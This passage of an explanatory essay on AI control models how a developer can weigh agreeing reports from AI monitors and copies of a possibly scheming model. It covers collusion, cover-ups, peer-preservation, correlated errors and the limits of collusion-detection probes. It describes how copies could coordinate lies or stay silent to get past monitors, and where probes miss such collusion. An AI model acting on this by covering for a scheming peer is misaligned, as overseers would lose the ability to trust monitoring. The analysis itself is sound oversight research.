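For example, suppose four copies each read a quarter of the subject's logs, and each quarter has an independent 50% chance of containing a warning sign. The developer wants to hold the subject back if there are at least two warning signs, and it considers both kinds of mistake equally bad. The copies all want the subject held back only if they are at least 60% sure that there are at least three.

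| Arrangement | What the developer does | How often it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The copies report separately | Always holds back | 31% |
| All four confer | Always holds back | 31% |
| Two pairs confer separately | Holds back if either pair raises an alarm | 25% |
| The two pairs also confer in secret | Holds back if either pair raises an alarm | 38% |

If the copies reported separately and honestly, one copy's warning would change the decision only when exactly one other copy had reported a warning. With two warnings in total, the copy would prefer deployment, so it would stay silent. Since every copy reasons this way, the developer ignores their reports and holds the subject back, because two or more warnings are more likely than not. That decision is wrong in the 5 of 16 combinations with fewer than two warnings.

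If all four confer, they act as a single witness and say that all is well whenever there are two warnings or fewer. Six of the 11 combinations that fit this message contain exactly two warnings, so the developer would be wrong more often than right if it deployed. It therefore ignores the witnesses again.

Now suppose the copies confer in two pairs, and a pair raises an alarm only if both of its quarters contain a warning. For a pair with two warnings, raising the alarm changes the decision only if the other pair is silent, meaning the other pair has found at most one warning. In two-thirds of those cases the other pair has found exactly one, so there are three in total. Two-thirds is above the 60% the copies require, so the pair with two warnings is willing to raise the alarm. If neither pair raises an alarm, the chance that there are two warnings is 44%, and the developer deploys. The developer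 is now wrong only when each pair has found one warning, which happens a quarter of the time.

The arrangement works because each pair has enough evidence to be worried but can't tell whether the other pair has found anything. If the pairs conferred in secret, they would raise an alarm only when there were at least three warnings. The developer, still treating silence as a sign of safety, would deploy in all six combinations with exactly two warnings. The developer would then be wrong 38% of the time, more often than if it had never asked the pairs.

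In this example, the developer does no better by keeping all four copies apart than by letting them all confer. Ali and Bohren similarly find that banning discussion brings no gain when a committee votes under a threshold rule and plays its preferred equilibrium. Wolinsky's groups do better than either arrangement because they allow some conversations and prevent others. Wolinsky finds that if the decision-maker can also commit to a rule in advance, it can in some cases get its best outcome in all but one state.

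This gives a developer a reason to split the logs among the copies and control what each copy sees. It doesn't help with the subject and the monitor in the running example, because both already know whether the subject is scheming and have nothing to learn from conferring. It also doesn't work if the copies want deployment regardless of the number of warnings, because even a pair that had found two warnings would then stay silent.

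### Witnesses with different training

The developer can also add a witness that does not share the copies' goal. One such witness can be enough if the developer deploys only when every witness says the subject is harmless, since this gives each witness a veto. Under majority rule, two copies could outvote it.

A model with different weights may have a different goal, but the developer can't be sure. Suppose each of two monitors always recognises scheming but has some chance of covering it up. If they are copies that always make the same choice, that chance must be below 21% for their denials to justify deployment, the same limit as for a single monitor. If they choose independently, the chance for each can be as high as about 45%, because both would then cover up only about 20% of the time. Training the monitors differently helps to the extent that it makes their choices independent. Models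 trained on similar data might still share a reluctance to harm other AI systems, like the one that may explain the peer-preservation results.

Diversity also makes peer scoring more robust, at least against mistakes and individual lies. Qiu and colleagues prove that when witnesses and experts have different prior beliefs, honesty is still approximately an equilibrium if there are enough of them and their beliefs are all drawn from the same population. When the panel is large and varied, a witness doesn't benefit from tailoring a lie to one listener. In a test with models from three different families, small experts again did well at telling honest models from deceptive ones. This makes it less likely that the method works only because honest copies of the same model write alike.

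The developer might also have an older or smaller model that it trusts because the model is too weak to scheme. Dasgupta and Ghosh found that if there is any chance that a trustworthy witness who is more accurate than a coin toss is judging each case, careful honesty is essentially the only equilibrium under their scoring rule. The developer does not need to know which witness is trustworthy. Witnesses who always say "harmless" score zero, so even a small chance that their reports will be compared with an honest one gives honesty a higher expected score.

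This result does not hold for witnesses who can coordinate on something irrelevant. With the scores in the earlier table, two witnesses who count lines earn 0.50 when the developer compares them with each other and 0 when it compares either with a trusted witness. If only one of them switches to honesty, it earns 0 when compared with the other and 0.32 when compared with a trusted witness that is also 90% accurate. Switching therefore raises its average score only if the developer uses the trusted witness for more than about 61% of the comparisons.

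A weak witness can also give evidence of its own. If it recognises a scheming subject half the time and never accuses a harmless one, its silence lowers the probability of scheming from 20% to 11%. That is more evidence than any number of copies that coordinate their lies can provide, though it isn't enough to justify deployment.

The same witness may discourage the copies from lying at all. Suppose they gain G from a successful lie and lose L when the weak witness exposes it. With a 50% chance of exposure, they lose on average by lying if L is greater than G. As with conflicting stories, L is zero if the developer responds to a failed lie the same way it responds to a confession. The developer can deter the copies only if it treats a confession better than a failed lie and the difference matters to the goal they share.

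## How much belief the agreement of copies deserves

Suppose the subject and the monitor have both reported that the subject is harmless. Their agreement is strong evidence if they are honest and no evidence if they are covering for the subject. The developer doesn't know which, so it has to combine the two possibilities in one likelihood ratio.

Suppose honest witnesses sometimes make mistakes, and each clears a harmless subject 95% of the time and a scheming one 10% of the time. (The subject itself is honest in this sense if its training would make it confess to scheming 90% of the time. A developer that finds this implausible can instead imagine two monitors running on the subject's weights.) If one witness clears the subject, the likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.10 = 9.5, which lowers the probability of scheming from 20% to 2.6%. If two witnesses clear it and their mistakes are independent,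 the ratios multiply to about 90, and the probability falls to 0.3%.

### The ceiling on agreement

Now suppose that if the subject is scheming, there is a probability c that the witnesses collude and all call it harmless. Otherwise they report honestly. For n witnesses who all clear the subject, the likelihood ratio is

0.95ⁿ / [c + (1 − c) × 0.1ⁿ].

The top line is the chance that n honest witnesses all clear a harmless subject. The bottom line adds the two ways they could all clear a scheming one, by colluding or by making the same mistake.

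| Chance of collusion, c | One witness | Two witnesses | Five witnesses | Ceiling, 1/c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5 | 90 | 77,000 | none |
| 5% | 6.6 | 15 | 15 | 20 |
| 10% | 5.0 | 8.3 | 7.7 | 10 |
| 18% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 4.3 | 5.6 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 3.3 |

The ratio can't exceed 1/c, because its numerator is at most 1 and its denominator is at least c. This ceiling holds however many witnesses the developer questions and however accurate they are.

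With c at 30%, two witnesses leave the probability of scheming at 7.8%, and the developer does not deploy. Collusion accounts for 7.7 of those 7.8 percentage points, so more accurate witnesses would hardly lower the probability. Even two witnesses that never made an honest mistake would leave it at 7.0%.

Deployment requires a ratio above 4.75. For two witnesses this means

0.9025 / [c + 0.01 × (1 − c)] > 4.75, that is, c < 18%.

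The limit is 11% for one witness and 16% for five. Two witnesses are best here because the second removes most of the risk of honest error, while each further witness mainly adds another chance of wrongly accusing a harmless subject. Going beyond two therefore makes unanimous clearance less likely for a harmless subject, but hardly less likely for a scheming one.

In large groups, unanimity can even count against the subject. With c at 30%, 24 witnesses who all clear it would raise the probability of scheming slightly above 20%, because 24 honest witnesses would agree only 29% of the time. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) analyses this effect in archaeological evidence, legal evidence and tests for prime numbers in cryptography. It finds that even a low rate of systemic failure makes high confidence very hard to reach. The effect is weaker if honest witnesses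 tend to make the same mistakes, since an honest group would then be unanimous more often.

### What an accusation adds

Colluding witnesses in this model never accuse the subject, so any accusation comes from a witness reporting honestly. Collusion therefore weakens accusations as evidence much less than it weakens denials. If the developer learns only that at least one of two witnesses accused the subject, the probability of scheming rises to 64% with c at 30%, compared with 72% if collusion were impossible.

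The 64% is an average over two very different cases.

| Reports from two witnesses, c = 30% | Chance if the subject is scheming | Chance if it is harmless | Probability of scheming afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both clear the subject | 30.7% | 90.25% | 7.8% |
| One accuses, one clears | 12.6% | 9.5% | 25% |
| Both accuse | 56.7% | 0.25% | 98% |

A lone accusation raises the probability that the subject is scheming only from 20% to 25%. Two honest witnesses would disagree about a scheming subject 18% of the time, but the 30% chance of collusion lowers this to 12.6%, not far above the 9.5% for a harmless subject. The accusation is still more than enough to prevent deployment, but the developer needs more evidence if it wants to know whether the subject is actually scheming, for example before retiring it.

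Accusations are informative because the witnesses are assumed to favour deploying the subject. A monitor that would take the subject's place, or earn a reward for exposing it, may favour blocking deployment. If there is a 10% chance that both witnesses falsely accuse a harmless subject, two accusations leave the probability of scheming at 58% instead of 98%. The ceiling also applies to accusations. If the chance of a joint false accusation is a, no number of accusations can have a likelihood ratio above 1/a in favour of scheming.

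The developer therefore has to consider what the accuser would lose if the accusation succeeded. If a monitor shares the subject's weights, wants to stay in use, and expects a successful accusation to lead the developer to retire those weights, then accusing the subject goes against the monitor's own interest. For the developer's immediate decision, a false accusation is also less dangerous than a false assurance of safety, because it leads the developer to hold back a harmless subject.

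### When accusers need each other

One safeguard against false accusations is to act only when two witnesses accuse the same person. Lee and Suen, in *Credibility of Crime Allegations*, give the example of Jerry Sandusky, a football coach first reported for child abuse in 2008. His accuser learned that the authorities needed more victims to come forward before they could charge him. They arrested him only after a witness made a second report in 2010.

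*Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2020) shows how requiring a second accuser can make witnesses less credible. In its model, a potential offender has two opportunities to commit an offence, and a different witness observes each one. Witnesses prefer to see an offender punished, but may also like or dislike the potential offender for reasons unrelated to the offence. A witness who makes an accusation suffers retaliation if the judge acquits.

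The judge convicts if the probability of at least one offence is high enough. This rule can lead to very different verdicts from judging each charge separately. If two independent charges are each 80% likely to be true, the chance that at least one is true is 96%. With a threshold of 90%, the judge would convict under this rule but acquit if judging each charge separately.

When the punishment is severe, the combined rule fails. The judge comes to convict only if both witnesses accuse, because if one accusation were enough, offending would be so risky that nobody would do it, and the judge would then have no reason to believe an accusation. The offender commits at most one offence, since a second would make a second accusation more likely. A witness that has seen an offence can therefore infer that the other witness probably has not, and that its own accusation would probably be the only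 one.

Let p be the chance that an accusation leads to conviction, G what the witness gains from conviction, and K what it loses through retaliation if the accusation fails. It accuses when

pG > (1 − p)K.

Suppose K is 1. A witness that saw the offence might gain 3 from a conviction but put p at only 20%. Its expected gain (0.2 × 3 = 0.6) is less than its expected loss (0.8 × 1 = 0.8), so it stays silent. A witness that saw nothing but has a grudge might gain 2 and put p at 40%, because it thinks the other witness is more likely to have seen something. Its expected gain (0.4 × 2 = 0.8) is more than its expected loss (0.6 × 1 = 0.6), so it accuses.

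Pei and Strulovici prove that, as the punishment grows, the likelihood ratio of even two accusations approaches 1. With a single witness, the ratio instead grows without limit and offences become rare, because the risk of retaliation then deters false accusations more than true ones. As witnesses are added under the combined rule, conviction comes to require an accusation from every witness, and the reports together contain less information than before.

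Judging each charge separately restores the value of the reports in their model. But a judge may find this rule hard to follow, because someone who has certainly committed one of two offences, and is equally likely to have committed either, might escape conviction. The alternative is a milder punishment. One accusation can then be enough to convict, and a potential offender tends to commit either both offences or neither. A witness that has seen an offence therefore expects the other witness to have seen one too, which encourages it to speak. There are fewer offenders, but each commits more offences.

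This problem does not arise in the running example because both witnesses know the same fact. It could arise if the developer assigned each monitor a different task to watch, penalised accusations that fail a check, and retired the subject only if both monitors accused it. A scheming subject could then misbehave on only one task, so that the monitor that saw it would have no support from the other. To avoid this, the developer could judge each accusation on the evidence for that act.

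### Honest mistakes that copies share

Copies may also agree on a false answer without intending to deceive. If both overlook the same clue, both will clear a scheming subject. Let s be the chance that a shared blind spot causes this. It enters the formula in the same place as c and caps the ratio at 1/s.

However, s has a limit that c lacks, because witnesses cannot share mistakes more often than they make them. In this example, honest witnesses miss a scheming subject 10% of the time. Even if two copies always made the same mistakes, their agreement would be as informative as one honest witness's report, which lowers the probability of scheming to 2.6%. The developer could also estimate the rate of honest mistakes from ordinary tests, but could not estimate the rate of collusion that way.

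Shared mistakes also leave less room for collusion. If the correlation between two witnesses' errors is r, the chance that both miss a scheming subject is 0.01 + 0.09r. The chance that both clear a harmless one also rises slightly, to 0.9025 + 0.0475r.

| Correlation between errors | Ratio for two honest witnesses | Probability of scheming | Highest c that still allows deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
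| 0 | 90 | 0.3% | 18% |
| 0.2 | 33 | 0.8% | 17% |
| 0.4 | 20 | 1.2% | 16% |
| 0.8 | 11 | 2.1% | 13% |
| 1 | 9.5 | 2.6% | 11% |

Recent measurements of models that judge other models' answers fall in the lower half of this range. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 among nine judges, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found 0.21 among ten. Both papers calculate how many independent judges would provide as much information by dividing the number of judges, n, by 1 + (n − 1)r, where r is the average correlation. The result is about 2.2 for the nine judges and 3.5 for the ten. This measure also has a ceiling, because it approaches 1/r as n grows. With a correlation of 0.39, no panel would be equivalent to more than about 2.6 independent judges.

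An average correlation may not show how often all the judges are wrong together. All nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the items, although independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. All nine were correct on 29%. So when the nine agreed, they may have been wrong up to 15% of the time.

Models from different companies share errors too. Kim, Garg and colleagues studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong on a multiple-choice question, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. On another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed more, but so did more accurate models, even when they shared neither company nor architecture. Two closely related Llama models gave the same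 wrong answer 97% of the time. A Google model and one from the company Writer did so more than 99% of the time, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 over 568 questions. Removing questions whose answers might have been in the training data did not lower the correlation. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

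Majority voting can fail for the same reason. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that 15 models voting together were right 84% of the time, while the best single model was right 91%. At least one of the 15 had the correct answer on 98% of the questions, but the models that were wrong mostly chose the same wrong option, so the correct answer could be outvoted.

Some of these figures don't apply to yes-or-no questions, where two witnesses who are both wrong necessarily give the same answer. For those questions, the developer needs to know how often the witnesses' mistakes coincide. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when at least one of them is wrong. For two witnesses that each miss a scheming subject 10% of the time, the figure would be about 5%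 if their errors were independent and 100% if they were identical.

Choosing varied monitors helps less than one might hope. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors. On one set of questions, judges from the same family had more correlated errors than judges from different families, but the panel of ten was still worth only 3.4 independent judges.

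### What philosophers say about agreeing witnesses

Philosophers have debated a similar question about testimony for decades, because some think beliefs can support one another as agreeing witnesses do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* traces the debate to a 1946 passage by C. I. Lewis about "relatively unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story". Lewis argued that their agreement can make the story highly probable even if each report alone is weak evidence. Several false witnesses would be unlikely to tell the same story, because each could have told any of a very large number of stories.

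Lewis also held that each report must have some credibility of its own. Laurence BonJour disagreed in 1985, claiming that agreement is enough if the witnesses are independent. Michael Huemer and later Erik Olsson proved Lewis right under the usual definition of independence, which requires that once we fix whether the claim is true, one report does not affect the probability of the other. Likelihood ratios then multiply, so two reports with a ratio of 1 each have a combined ratio of 1 × 1 = 1, and adding more such reports does not change it.

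Lewis's positive claim needs a strong connection between agreement and truth. Olsson and Shogenji (2004), in *Can we trust our memories?*, conclude that this connection depends on a further assumption, the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every alternative when nothing favours one over another. For Lewis's witnesses, the principle makes all the false stories equally likely.

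That assumption matters for the developer that asked why a configuration file changed overnight. Suppose honest witnesses always give the true reason, while witnesses covering for a scheming subject each independently choose one of ten innocent explanations, with the same probability that each has of being true when the subject is harmless. For an explanation with probability p, both witnesses give it with probability p if the subject is harmless and p² if the subject is scheming, so a match on that explanation favors harmlessness by a ratio of 1/p.

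If all ten explanations are equally common, any match has a ratio of 10 and lowers the probability of scheming to 2.4%. If liars choose "routine update" 80% of the time, a match on it has a ratio of only 1.25 and leaves the probability at 17%. A match on one of the other nine has a ratio of 45.

*Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026) makes the same point about eyewitnesses in court. Two independent witnesses who tell the same unusual story can be more convincing than the sum of their separate contributions, because they would be unlikely to invent it separately. This holds for copies only if they chose their stories separately. Copies that can exchange messages, or that find a story in files they have both read, can agree on an unusual story as easily as on a common one.

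This example does not contradict Olsson's proof. Each report alone does not change the probability that the subject is scheming, but it raises the probability of the explanation it gives for the file change, so it has the individual credibility that Lewis required.

Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proved in 2003 that no measure of how well a set of reports fits together can always rank sets by how likely they are to be true, even when the sources are independent and equally reliable. For some pairs of sets, the sources' reliability determines which set is more probable. In *Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, they describe coherence as a property that increases confidence when the information comes from independent and partially reliable sources. Some philosophers reject the independence condition in these proofs, and others, including Poston in *Coherence & Confirmation* (2021), argue that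 the results have limited significance for theories of knowledge. The developer has a more basic problem because it cannot assume the copies are independent or reliable.

### Estimating the chance of collusion

The developer can calculate c as the chance that the copies prefer to hide the scheming, times the chance that they then try to, times the chance that their answers match. Suppose the first is 50% and the second is 60%. On a yes-or-no question a match is certain, so c is 30%. If the developer asks for an explanation instead and the lies match 64% of the time, c is 19%, still just above the limit. If the developer asks for three unrelated details and the lies have a 26% chance of matching on all of them, c falls to 8%.

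The developer doesn't need to know c exactly. The chance that both witnesses clear a scheming subject rises linearly with c, so the developer can use the average of the values it considers possible. If it thinks c is equally likely to be 10% or 30%, it should use 20%, and with that value it should not deploy.

The developer could estimate c by experiment if it had cases in which the subject really was scheming. It would not need many, because if c were 18% or more, the chance of seeing no collusion in 16 cases would be less than 5%. Making the cases representative would be harder, since copies that collude only when the stakes are high, or only when they don't suspect a test, would pass all 16.

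Another approach is to examine the witnesses' internal activity as they write, using small classifiers called probes. Earlier work reported that probes could identify colluding agents almost perfectly, but Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, found that these probes mostly detected whether an agent had been instructed to collude.

In Mohsin and Rahman's main experiment, groups of three to eight copies of the open-weight model Qwen3-14B discussed a decision for four rounds and then voted. Some agents were privately instructed to steer the group towards the worse option without being noticed. The new element was agents that received the same instruction and refused it. They scored each probe by how often it would rank a random colluder above a random agent of another kind, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

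A published probe scored 0.46 at telling colluders from refusers. A second published method, which the researchers had to rebuild, flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers. The researchers' own best probe, whose training examples included refusers, scored 1.00, but its score fell to 0.61 when they removed the instruction and the private messages from the text the model processed. The same test on other models and on a code-review task gave scores of 0.75 to 0.80. So most, but not all, of the signal came from the instruction.

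Reading the conversation was even less useful. In 57% of the attempts, no colluder argued for the group's hidden target in public before the vote. A classifier given each agent's publicly supported option in every round caught only 5% of attempts at a false-alarm rate of 1% among innocent groups.

To study the decision to collude, Mohsin and Rahman instructed other agents to collude but told them they could choose whether to go along. An agent counted as joining if it either agreed in private or voted for the target. By that measure, 1,802 agents (76%) joined and 560 refused. Only 674, or 29% of the total, both agreed in private and voted for the target. Even the lower rate is above the developer's 18% limit. Neither rate estimates c for the subject and the monitor, because Mohsin and Rahman had invited these agents to collude.

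A probe trained on these free choices scored 0.73 with the instruction removed, so the model's internal activity contains some trace of the decision. Used as an alarm, the best version of the probe caught 45% of attempts with a 1% false alarm rate. If it worked equally well on the developer's witnesses, the absence of an alarm would be useful evidence. With c at 30%, two witnesses that clear the subject without setting off the probe would leave the probability of scheming at 4.6%, just low enough to deploy.

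The result depends on the kind of collusion. When Mohsin and Rahman trained the goal of colluding into the weights, with no instruction in any prompt, the same kind of probe flagged only 14% of the groups. At that rate, the probability of scheming would be about 6.8%. The probe that mostly detects instructions ranked these agents better, with a score of 0.995, and flagged every colluding group. But it also flagged 21 to 28% of the innocent groups, so it would need a new threshold. It may also have detected traces of the training examples instead of a goal.

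That experiment compared agents whose weights contained the goal with agents whose weights did not. The subject and the monitor have the same weights, so the developer would need a different model, known to be honest, for comparison. The researchers also tried their probe on recorded cases in which agents had started colluding without instruction, and it scored 0.50. A simple word-based classifier scored 0.89 on those cases because the agents discussed their plans openly. Copies that lie without communicating would not need to discuss their plans.
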